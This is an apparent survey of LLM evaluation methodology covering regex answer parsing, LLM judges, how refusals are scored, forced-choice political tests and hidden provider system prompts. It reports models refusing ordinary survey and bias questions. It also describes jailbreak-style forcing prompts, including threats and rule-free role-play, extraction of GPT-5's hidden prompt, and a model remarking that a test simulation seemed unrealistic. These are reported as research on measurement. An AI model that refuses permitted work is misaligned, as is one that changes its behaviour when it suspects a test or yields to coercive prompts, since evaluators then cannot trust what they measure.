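*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European open-weight model, includes a smaller comparison that uses human reading as the standard. It tested three other open-weight models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The prompt asked for the words "the answer is X". A regex scored the replies, a panel of three language models judged them, and a person read all 1,200.

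| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B: regex / human | Qwen-3-32B: regex / human | Gemma-3-27B: regex / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84% / 89% | 79% / 85% | 80% / 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% / 66% | 59% / 73% | 59% / 59% |
| GSM8K | 57% / 92% | 59% / 90% | 82% / 93% |
| GPQA | 42% / 50% | 54% / 62% | 46% / 46% |

On MMLU, Gemma scored a point higher than Qwen under the regex, but Qwen scored five points higher under the human reader and four points higher under the panel of models. The report attributes this largely to Gemma's stricter adherence to formatting conventions. Rankings also reverse on the other three benchmarks. Llama beats Gemma on MMLU-Pro and GPQA under the human reader but loses under the regex, and Llama and Qwen switch order on GSM8K.

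A five-point gap on only 100 questions is too small to show which model knows more. The parser's error is more certain because the regex and the human scored the same replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Neither tested an API-only model, so they show how much a parser can separate the scores of model families but not how API-only models would do.

### Why do failures cluster by family?

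Models pick up different layout habits because their developers train them on different examples of good replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest differences in model size, instruction-tuning data and alignment methods as possible causes. *EuroLLM-22B* lists bold, italic and boxed answers as variations that its regexes could not reliably capture. Models often use a typesetting command to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box.

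Larger models do not necessarily avoid the problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the regex could not parse 20.2% of the replies from Llama-3 3B and 92.1% of those from Llama-3 70B. Results also vary by task within a model family. Gemma-3 lost almost nothing on multiple-choice questions, but its 4B, 12B and 27B models lost 28 to 31 points when they had to quote a short answer from a passage. They followed the format almost perfectly on that task, but their answers were often too wordy for a measure that compares their words with those in the answer key.

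The figures from Nowak and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training. They adapted the MMLU-Pro chain of extraction rules so that 13 open-weight models could answer with an option's full text, and counted how often each rule supplied the answer. The first rule extracted answers from over 95% of the replies from ten models and 92% from an eleventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but only 73% and 84% from the two DeepSeek models.

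Both of these are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model. One started from the base version of Qwen3-8B. The ordinary tuned version of Qwen3-8B satisfied the first rule 98.6% of the time, so DeepSeek's training seems to explain the difference. Nowak and colleagues found that most of the failures were formatting problems, such as missing spaces.

Their parser tries the last sentence of the reply before picking an option at random. It had to use the last sentence for 17% of the replies from one DeepSeek model and 10% from the other, but it picked at random only once in the whole MMLU-Pro experiment. The reported failure rate for both DeepSeek models is therefore 0.00%, which doesn't reflect how often the parser had to use the last sentence.

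These parsing failures can't happen when a study scores a model by the probabilities of the answer options, because there is no reply to parse. *EuroLLM-22B* gives this as its reason for scoring models without instruction tuning by option likelihood. Markdown can still affect first-token scoring, since a model that often bolds its answers may put its probability on the asterisks instead of the letter.

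Option-string scoring also lowers measured accuracy, and can lower it more than the parser does. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several ways of getting answers from their models, averaging accuracy over all the models.

| How the answer was obtained | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option likelihood | 39.9% | 21.1% | 25.9% |
| Reply limited to "Final answer: X" | 59.4% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
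| Reasoning allowed before "Final answer: X" | 62.0% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| No format requested | 60.5% | 42.6% | 28.8% |

On MMLU, scores from option likelihood were 22 points lower than scores from replies that allowed reasoning. Lack of reasoning explains little of this gap, because replies limited to the final answer still scored 19.5 points higher than option likelihood. A study that scores open-weight models by likelihood and API-only models with a strict regex could therefore lower both groups' scores, by amounts that depend on the models. This applies to designs like that of CompMath-MCQ, which uses a strict answer tag for API-only models. Opinion items have no accuracy score, and the direction of the bias depends on which choices the models tend to express in an unexpected form.

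### Can new grading rules reverse an open-weight lead?

In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (October 2026) tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on a cybersecurity benchmark. In each of its 50 tasks, a model reads a report on an attack, searches computer logs for evidence, and writes rules to detect similar attacks. The researchers thought the benchmark's stage scores mostly recorded what a model had done or mentioned, so they added measures of what it finally submitted. The table gives each group's median score.

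| Stage | Benchmark's score: open / closed | New measure: open / closed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the attack techniques | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| Running queries on the logs | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.96 |
| Final detection query | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.71 |
| Final detection rule | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.88 |

The new measures reverse the open-weight lead on the first two stages. The second reversal comes from a change in the passing criterion, not from format. The benchmark passes a model if at least two different queries returned data, while the new measure passes it if it tested the query it submitted. GPT-5.6-terra rose from 0.52 to 1.00 because it ran few queries but always tested the one it submitted.

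The first reversal is closer to an extraction problem. Attack techniques have standard codes, and the benchmark searches for the correct codes anywhere in the model's output, including its reasoning, although the model is never told to give them. It gives no credit for the code of a more specific variant of the right technique. The new measure scores only the techniques tagged in the submitted rule, uses three language models to judge whether they match the key, and subtracts credit for wrong tags.

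With these changes, GPT-5.6-sol's published recall, the share of correct techniques it named, rose from 0.43 to 0.73. The old method already searched everything the model wrote, so searching less of it cannot have raised recall. The rise must come from judges accepting the right technique under a different code. Median recall is 0.69 for open-weight models and 0.73 for closed ones, so the order of the two groups reverses even before wrong tags count against a model.

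Access to reasoning text may also have contributed, because the old method could search the reasoning of all 19 open-weight models, while four of the closed models return their reasoning encrypted and two return none. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 returns no reasoning text and still scored 0.71 on the old measure. Garg and colleagues do not separate the effects of more lenient matching, a narrower search and the penalty for wrong tags.

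The researchers describe only the benchmark's score for the detection query as dependent on output format. The benchmark grades the rows of data that the model pasted into its answer, without running the query. When the researchers ran the queries, the closed models' lead grew from 7 to 14 points. This is consistent with format having hurt the closed models more, but the new measure also covers only 36 of the tasks and accounts for attack events that the query missed.

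So formatting in the narrow sense explains neither reversal, although overly strict matching probably explains much of the first. The medians also depend heavily on which models the study included, because the open-weight group has several small models. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every new measure.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is a more tolerant regex that strips out asterisks and accepts more phrasings. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that finding the best regex for every model would be tedious. Using a different parser for each model family would also add another difference in scoring method. A tolerant rule such as "take the last letter" also misreads some answers that a stricter rule would have missed.

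Using a better method only on replies that a regex cannot parse does not help much either. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier with 210 million parameters to decide whether a reply matches the correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, their regex scored 88.8% of replies correctly. Adding the classifier only where the regex had failed to parse a reply raised this to 90.5%, while using the classifier for every reply gave 97.7%. The fallback achieved less than a fifth of the gain from using the classifier throughout, because most of the errors were in replies that the regex had parsed.

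The full classifier is a practical option for questions with an answer key. About 100,000 labelled replies and two hours of training on a graphics processor were enough for multiple-choice tasks, and it processes a reply in about a fifth of a second on a laptop. It was also nearly as accurate on models whose replies were not in its training data. However, a good average can hide differences in its accuracy between model families, which matter when comparing those families. On mathematics, it judged 94% to 97% of the LFM-2 models' replies correctly, but only 81% to 84% of the Ministral-3 models' replies.

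This classifier compares the reply with a correct answer, so it can't be used for opinion items, which have none. One could instead train a classifier to identify the option a reply chose, as Wang and colleagues did for their Pew questions. The training data would have to include replies from every model family in the study and a label for replies that choose no option.

Language models can also act as judges without special training. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the panel's verdicts correlated with the human reader's at 0.96 or higher for every model and benchmark, while the regex's correlation fell as low as 0.34. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between judges. Qwen-3 14B gave the right verdict on 98.6% of MMLU replies, but Qwen-3 0.6B did so on only 50.2%, which is about chance. Three models built for judging managed only 57% to 67%. Letting the general-purpose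 judges reason first did not make them more accurate.

All these results come from checking a reply against a known answer. Opinion items are harder to judge when the reply leans towards an option without choosing it, because the judge may record a choice the model never made. A sensible approach is to have the judge identify only which option the reply selects, with "none" allowed. People should then check a sample from each model family, since an overall agreement rate can hide a judge's tendency to misread one family's style.

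Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes, asked for the chosen option's full text, and used a small model to turn the reply and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The option whose list is most similar to the reply's counts as the answer. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third, and in a test with one model it took only 3% more time. On MMLU-Pro, there was almost no improvement on average.

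For opinion items, this matching has two weaknesses that the study did not test. A measure of similar meaning may not separate "admit more immigrants" from "admit fewer immigrants" well, because they differ by only one word. The method also picks the nearest option for any text, including a refusal.

Constrained decoding prevents this problem by allowing only valid answers as output. Bean and colleagues did this with their open-weight models, and some APIs can enforce a fixed output format. But if the reply may contain only a letter, the result is the same as first-token scoring. Letting the model write freely first and constraining only a final answer field avoids this, though the instruction to fill in a field may still affect which answer the model chooses.

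The type of format matters too. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested six open-weight and three closed models on Markdown code blocks, which begin and end with the same mark, usually three backticks. If a model wraps its whole reply in such a block and puts another inside it, the end of the inner block can close the outer one early. A program that extracts the outer block then gets only part of the reply.

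In the main test, 38.0% of complete outputs had acceptable content but a broken or unsafe boundary. That figure overstates the everyday problem, since a third of the prompts told the model to wrap its reply. It also comes from long documents with code, not from one-letter answers. JSON, a data format whose opening and closing brackets differ, was much less vulnerable. A study that needs structured replies is therefore safer using distinct opening and closing marks than a code block.

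### Isn't following the format part of the task?

A model that writes a paragraph when the prompt asks for a single letter has not followed instructions, and a company that feeds replies into other software has good reason to count this as a failure. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not affect a score for knowledge or reasoning. *EuroLLM-22B* would leave format-following to dedicated tests such as IFEval, which checks whether models follow explicit instructions.

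Their position is even stronger when the test measures values. Bolding an answer has no bearing on how much a model values honesty, and no theory of the trait justifies changing the score because of it. The regex is also a poor test of whether a model follows formatting instructions. It penalised Gemma heavily on the passage questions, even though Gemma's replies followed the requested format, and it gave full credit to models whose usual formatting happened to match the pattern.

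The argument for penalizing format errors fails when a study scores only the API-only models on written replies, because the open-weight models then can't make such errors. A researcher who thinks format should count can have every model write its answer, and report the share of replies that follow the format instruction separately from the answers they give.

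## How should refusals and other non-answers be counted?

If a model responds to the immigration item with "I don't have personal opinions", the reply contains no choice for a parser to extract, but the researcher still has to record something. Studies follow different rules for these replies, and the rule used can determine which of two models appears to favour an option more.

### One item under seven rules

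Suppose an item describes an offer and asks the model to accept or reject it. In 100 replies, an API-only model accepts 45 times, rejects 15 times and refuses to answer 40 times. Its acceptance rate depends on how many of the refusals the researcher treats as acceptances:

acceptance rate = (45 + 40w) / 100

Here w is the share of refusals treated as acceptances. The table compares the results with an open-weight model's score of 65%, which is computed from the probabilities of the two options.

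| Rule for the 40 refusals | w | API-only model accepts | Open-weight model (65%) looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as not accepting | 0 | 45% | 20 points higher |
| Set each to 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% | Equal |
| Draw an answer at random | About 0.5 | About 65% | About equal |
| Drop them | 0.75 | 75% | 10 points lower |
| Ask again until the model answers | 0.75, if the odds stay the same | 75% | 10 points lower |
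| Fill in the most common answer | 1 | 85% | 20 points lower |
| Report them as a third category | None | 45% accept, 15% reject, 40% refuse | No single comparison |

The first rule is the closest equivalent to marking a non-answer wrong, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical exam. It makes sense for measuring how often the model will actually accept, but it is a lopsided measure of preference because the same rule gives a rejection rate of only 15%.

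Dropping refusals amounts to assuming that they would have split three to one, like the other replies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, drops them in its main analysis and, as a check, replaces them with the item's most common answer. In this example, the check would raise the acceptance rate from 75% to 85%, but it would not test whether the refusals lean towards rejection.

Under Scherrer and colleagues' mix of dropping and the 0.5 rule, the result also depends on how the refusals are spread across wordings. Suppose the 100 replies come from ten wordings, with ten replies each. If four wordings get only refusals, those four score 50%, the other six average 75%, and the overall rate is 65%. If every wording gets four refusals and the remaining replies split the same way as before, the overall rate is 75%.

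Resubmitting a refused prompt often rests on the same assumption as dropping it, though it looks more careful. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political mimicry, resubmits a failed prompt up to five times. If the chance of refusal is 40% on every attempt, all six attempts fail in only 0.4% of cases, and the answers still split three to one. The final data would then contain almost no trace of the refusals, but the study discloses them by reporting refusal rates from the first attempt.

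In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political tests and retried each invalid answer up to ten times. If every retry failed, he left the answer blank, or picked one at random for the three tests that don't allow blanks. He needed random answers for only 105 of 96,240 questions, so they can hardly have affected his results. The retries matter more, since a third of GPT-4's responses were invalid.

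Without any assumption about the refusals, we can conclude only that the API-only model's acceptance rate is between 45% and 85%. The range is 40 points wide because the model refused 40% of the time. The open-weight model's 65% may be no more certain, because scoring only the answer options leaves out its refusals. If the two options receive 60% of its probability and refusals receive the rest, its acceptance rate is between 39% and 79%.

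Even the range assumes that the model has an unstated preference between accepting and rejecting each time it refuses. If it has no such preference, no answers are missing, and the three shares in the last row are the complete result.

### Refusals, hedges, blocked requests and cut-off replies

Many non-answers are not refusals in the ordinary sense. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) read 100 invalid replies that ten models gave to the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. In 95% of the replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% refused to answer. Another 63% argued both sides and 22% argued one side. A one-sided argument shows some leaning, and researchers lose that information if they treat all invalid replies alike.

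Other studies define refusal more broadly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it discusses the topic at length. Refusal rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

Small details in how refusals are detected can also change the results. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their first search missed 20 refusals because the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans, and missing them lowered the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

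A refusal from an API-only model may come from software the provider runs around the model. Timoneda explains that a provider can add a classifier that blocks a request before it reaches the model, or a filter that changes the answer afterwards, and outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced the result. He cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. Those refusals could have come from the model's training or from the software around it. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware avoid such filters unless they add them.

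Retrying works badly against a filter that gives identical requests the same result, as OpenAI's Decisions API does with its refusals. If the filter blocks an item, all 100 replies are missing. Dropping them leaves the item with no score, while the 0.5 rule scores it as an even split.

Token limits cause another kind of non-answer. A model that explains itself first may reach the limit before it names an option. If the limit also covers hidden reasoning, the reply can come back empty. Neither case shows whether the model was willing to answer, so it is sensible to raise the limit and ask again. Dropping these replies could bias the results toward whichever option the model chooses in its shorter replies.

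Rozado capped replies at 100 tokens. When he raised the cap to 300, lowered the temperature and removed the closing request to pick an option, the average share of invalid replies rose from 11% to 20%. The missing request probably explains most of the rise, but he made all three changes together, so the effect of the cap alone is unknown.

### Which questions does each model leave unanswered?

Dropping non-answers would do little harm if they occurred at random, but if they are concentrated on particular questions, each model is scored on a different set of items.

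Suppose two models would each agree with ten mild statements 60% of the time and with ten sensitive ones 90% of the time. The first model answers everything and scores 75%. The second refuses all the sensitive items and scores 60% when refusals are excluded, so the 15-point gap comes entirely from the refusals.

Kashif and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a study of bias. They wrote prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. Half the prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting the person a room, and half asked what action to take. Of the three small open-weight models tested, Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 154 times.

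| Prompts to Llama 3.1 8B | Refused, American | Refused, North Korean | Answers left, American | Answers left, North Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it would feel | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 40 | 17 |
| What action to take | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 27 | 2 |

With refusals excluded, the result for how Llama treats North Koreans in the second set is based on only two replies, compared with 60 for each of the other models. All three models have open weights, so the example also shows that refusals can differ as much within that group as between it and the API-only models.

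Kashif and colleagues kept refusals and scored them as ordinary text, which distorted their measurements of bias. One of their word lists counted refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to face less bias. Another flagged every refusal, but only because the list included "can", which the program found inside "can't". The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias in the answers, and suggest a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

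Refusals can also vary with the experimental condition. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that in one replicated study, Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to answer when it received no information and in most of the conditions about fracking, while Claude 3 Haiku's missing answers were mainly in the conditions about carbon nanotubes. Another replicated study showed no clear pattern in the missing answers. If a treatment makes a model refuse more often, comparing only the remaining answers can create or hide a treatment effect.

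One option is to keep only the items that every model answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, leaves out questions that at least one model refused completely. Two of these, on the respondent's left-right political position and on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work, were also the questions that people skipped most, with non-response rates of 14.9% and 13.2%.

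Scoring only the questions that every model answered compares the models on the same questions, but mostly on the safer ones. It also means that one model's refusal removes a question for every model, so adding one model to a study can change the scores of all the others.

### Do API-only models still refuse more?

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) put survey questions about American politics, on topics such as abortion and immigration, to 30 open and 13 closed models. The average response rate was 76% for the open models and 45% for the closed ones. If a model failed to answer, the researchers prompted it again, telling it to play a character free of its usual rules. If that failed too, they recorded the answer as missing.

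With gaps that large, the way non-answers are counted could easily affect scores more than a difference in political views would. Rates also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 26 points among the open models and 29 among the closed ones. Newer models tended to answer more often.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They asked 32 models how far a person in a story was responsible or to blame, with the options "high", "medium", "low" and "no". Across all models and prompts, 98.49% of outputs contained a valid answer. Most of the nine closed models answered every question, and the larger shortfalls were among the open models. The next table gives valid-output rates for the responsibility questions.

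| Model | Access | Answer directly | Reason step by step | Answer, then reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4.3 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step-3.7-flash | Closed | 100% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 100% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 100% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| InternLM2.5 1.8B | Open | 100% | 91.4% | 89.5% |

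Llama 3.1 8B answered every question when told to reply directly, so the subject evidently did not cause it to refuse. Its invalid outputs appeared when the prompt required more writing, and they are more likely to be replies that never reached a proper label than refusals.

Yu and colleagues leave invalid outputs out of their accuracy scores. Their other measure ranks the people in a story by blame or responsibility, and one invalid output removes the whole story. Llama 3.1 8B gives valid answers to these questions 91.5% of the time on average. At that rate, about 23% of three-person stories would be dropped, assuming the failures are independent. The researchers therefore report valid-output rates alongside the scores, noting that high agreement does not show that a model reliably produces a usable answer.

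The newer models probably explain part of the contrast with 2024, but what the question asks also matters. Blaming a character in a story doesn't require a model to state a political opinion of its own. A model may also answer a political question when it speaks for someone else. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Gemini and GPT-5-mini answered survey questions in the role of individuals described to them. On questions such as whether to allow immigrants or redistribute income, the parser matched all but at most two of each model's 14,000 answers. Human respondents gave between 18 and 332 non-answers to the same questions.

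Models still often refuse when asked for their own view. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, three closed and three open, in which the user revealed a political identity, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered users of every identity, while the open-weight Gemma 4 31B refused them all. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. At least on this question, open weights therefore no longer predict whether a model refuses.

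These results also show how scoring refusals at the midpoint of a scale can mislead. Timoneda uses a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If refusals are scored as 5, a model that always refuses averages 5, but so can a model that gives everyone a balanced answer or one that tells liberals 10 and conservatives 0. Timoneda records separately whether a system answers and what position it takes, and puts bounds on the results to allow for users who got no answer.

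### Does forcing a choice reveal a preference or create one?

A researcher can try to prevent non-answers, rather than count them, by insisting that the model choose an option. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had done this. They argue that if a model takes a side only when pressed, its choice is weak evidence of its political values.

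The researchers first gave the ten models the statements and options with no instruction to choose. Neither GPT-4 version gave any valid answers. Llama2-Chat 7B gave valid answers 6.5% of the time, and the first version of Mistral 7B, the most compliant model, did so 75.8% of the time. To test the effect of pressure, the researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, starting with "Only answer with the label" and ending with the threat that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

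Mistral gave 100% valid answers under every forcing instruction, but GPT-4 still gave few or none. The Llama2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added threats. The effect of forcing on the amount of missing data therefore depends on the model family, and a wording that works for one family can make another refuse more.

The forced answers were also unstable. Across minor rewordings of the question, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Their overall results were steadier, staying in the test's left-libertarian quadrant under every wording.

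Defenders of fixed-choice tests rely on that kind of consistency. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the format cannot capture the full range of a model's views, but defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It cites Rozado's study, in which the models he tested came out left of centre on most of his 11 tests, although the Nolan Test placed most of them in the centre. Agreement between these tests is weaker support than it seems, because all 11 required the model to pick from a list. If forcing a choice pushes a model's answers to the left, it could do so on every test.

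Studies that let models answer more freely give better evidence. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses, mostly free text, from 11 models and used a classifier to label them as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Neutral answers stayed in the calculation and pulled a model's score towards zero. Instruction-tuned models still leaned left, but the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with questions from the World Values Survey.

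This suggests that forcing does not create the whole lean. However, Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier was less than 90% confident in its label. This may have removed many hedged replies, which are probably harder to classify.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, reached a different conclusion by treating avoidance as a result in itself. They collected free-text responses to 105 political statements and used a language model to label each response as one of four levels of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a side in 92.55% of cases and Llama 3.2 1B in 55.02%.

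Their analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid each statement, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(avoids the statement) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the model's general tendency to avoid answering. β is the level of that tendency at which a model would avoid this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid from models that don't. This lets a researcher distinguish a reticent model from a statement that almost every model avoids. The second stage places the remaining answers on a scale from left to right.

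Wachter and colleagues conclude that unmodified models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested, because they mostly avoid taking a position. This fairly describes what users of those models would have seen, but it doesn't show that the models have no leaning, since ChatGPT's position in the second stage is based on only about 7% of its responses. After the researchers trained versions of ChatGPT on left-wing or right-wing material, avoidance fell below 2%, so it was evidently a result of training that further training could remove.

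Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that pressuring models to answer does not change their answers. For most models, topic scores under the ordinary prompt and the role-playing prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are proportional. But when all scores are positive, cosine similarity can be high even if the scores differ considerably. Two models that score 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 3, 3 on four topics have a similarity of 0.90, although they differ by two points on half of the topics. The comparison also cannot cover the questions in dispute, which are those that a model answers only under pressure.

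A forced choice measures what a model picks when it has to pick, which is useful if software will accept only one of the listed options. To call the pick a preference, a researcher needs evidence that the model makes the same choice under different ways of forcing and that the choice matches what it says when free to decline. Neither check was possible for GPT-4 on the Political Compass Test, because it gave almost no valid answers with or without pressure to choose.

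## What do hidden provider instructions change?

Röttger and colleagues found that the wording of an instruction can determine whether a model picks an option at all. They wrote their own instructions, so they could publish them. With an API-only model, the provider may add instructions that the researcher doesn't see. If those instructions affect the answers, two models with identical weights could score differently on the same visible prompt.

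### What a model receives along with the question

Software combines several messages into the single stretch of text that a chat model receives as input. The first message is usually a system prompt, which contains general instructions for the conversation. In an early description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) sorts messages by who writes them. "Platform" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever builds an application, and "user" messages from the person asking. These roles determine which instruction has priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that developers and users cannot override the rules at the highest levels.

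A researcher who uses OpenAI's API therefore writes instructions at the developer level, even if their software calls the field a system prompt. The table compares such a request with one sent to an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer.

| Part of the input | API-only model | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own message | May exist, usually unreadable | None beyond the template's default text |
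| Chat template and default text | Usually hidden | Readable and editable |
| Tools, such as web search | Researcher chooses them, but the provider may add text | Researcher can read all the text |
| Researcher's system prompt | Researcher writes it | Researcher writes it |
| The item and its options | Researcher writes them | Researcher writes them |

Running a model locally does not remove default instructions. Kim and Kang describe defaults in Qwen2.5 and Ministral-3, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has them too. A user printed its default text in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The system message, none of which came from the user's script, identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff (the point where its training data ends) and 28 August 2025 as the current date, and sets reasoning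 effort to medium. It also lists the "channels", or labelled parts, that a reply can contain.

The date in the prompt can vary with the software. The library *chat-prompts 0.35.2* gives gpt-oss a fixed default date of 6 August 2025. Ollama, a program for running models locally, had a template with a placeholder for the current date, and users reported in *Can't run on Ollama* that the placeholder caused an error. OpenAI's own tool for building gpt-oss prompts lets a researcher set the date and the reasoning effort. Two laboratories could therefore run the same weights with different dates, but they could print their full inputs, find the difference and remove it.

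### The GPT-5 case

OpenAI has confirmed that it adds text to some API requests. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, someone replying on its behalf said that it appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message for GPT-4o mini. They said the model was more likely to make mistakes about the past year's events without that sentence. They also said that such changes were rare and that failing to document this one was a mistake.

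The problem returned with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported that the model gave the correct date when he asked for it through the API. A model's weights don't contain the current date, so it had to be in the input. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, GPT-5 still gave the date, but in French.

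Other users published what they believed was the rest of the hidden text. The version Willison quotes describes the model as an assistant that people reach through an API, and says that a program may need to parse its output. It also sets a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 (minimal content) to 10 (the fullest detail), which any developer or user request about length should override. The version in *TO OPENAI*, a forum thread from the same month, includes an instruction to avoid heavy formatting such as Markdown, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and tables unless someone explicitly requests it.

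Anyone can check the date against a calendar. The rest is the model's account of its instructions, and such accounts can be plausible but inaccurate. Willison suspected that the text was accurate but could not confirm it.

Two pieces of evidence support parts of it. Its line about valid channels is identical to one in the gpt-oss template, which OpenAI published. OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide, which a forum user quotes in *FYI*, confirms that GPT-5 does not use Markdown by default in the API. Neither settles the question, because training could explain both. A model trained throughout on the channel line could reproduce it, and OpenAI could have trained the model to avoid Markdown without mentioning it in a prompt.

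A later case shows that these accounts can mislead. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and cited its system prompt. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 out of the model without web search. Either OpenAI's hidden text contained the wrong cutoff or the model misreported it, and it is impossible to tell which from the reply.

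#### When the real date conflicts with a simulated one

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, found that the real date interfered with its evaluations. It sets its simulations in the future so it can reuse them on later models. In one run from September 2025, GPT-5 mini wrote in its reasoning that the simulated date, 10 August 2026, conflicted with its system date of 17 September 2025, and raised the possibility of asking the user whether to simulate the later date. In another run, it wrote that the simulation seemed simplified because suppliers would accept payment and deliver in response to an email.

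A developer described a similar problem in February 2026, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer's test required a model to treat a particular day as the present, because it supplied search results from that day and asked for the best date to schedule something. In a simpler check, the developer told four models to act as if it were 6 February 2026, then asked for the date. GPT-5.2 and preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction.

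This test is small, with one published reply per model, but it shows how hidden text can change what an evaluation measures. The developer wanted to compare scheduling ability, but the scores would also have reflected how each model resolved a conflict between two dates.

By August 2026, a model's answer could depend on which tools a request included. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes a test run late in the evening of 13 August in Bogotá, when it was already 14 August in UTC. GPT-5.6 Luna was given the local date. It answered 13 August without tools, but 14 August when OpenAI's web search was available, even though it never ran a search. Several attempted fixes failed, including giving the search tool the local time zone and repeating the local date after the question.

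Input tokens in the same test rose from 61 to 4,497. This is stronger evidence of added text than the model's own account, because it comes from the service's usage records. The increase shows how much text came with the tool but not its content, some of which presumably explained how to use web search. The count of 61 may also be incomplete. The two visible messages would take up most of those tokens, so any longer default instructions were either absent or not counted.

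### What do providers disclose?

OpenAI now advises developers, in *Using GPT-5.5*, to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. The guide doesn't confirm the wording of any hidden message that contains the date. It also lists "medium" as the default for the API's verbosity setting.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to further transparency for consumer products such as ChatGPT when it significantly changes a model's behaviour through system messages. This commitment may not extend to researchers who use the API.

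Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. In March 2026, its *System prompts* page listed the current date as an example of the information they provide. In a version from June, Anthropic describes a prompt that also encourages behaviours such as discussing topics factually and objectively, and states that updates to it do not apply to the Claude API. A values questionnaire could therefore get different answers from the app and the API even if both used the same Claude model. Anthropic's statement about updates does not rule out other additions to API requests.

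The February 2026 date test is only weak evidence about whether Google supplies a date. Both Gemini models accepted the simulated date, but they might have done so even if Google had supplied a different one, because they could have been following the developer's instruction. In 2025, Andon Labs believed that OpenAI was the only provider whose API gave the model the current date.

### How could hidden text change a score?

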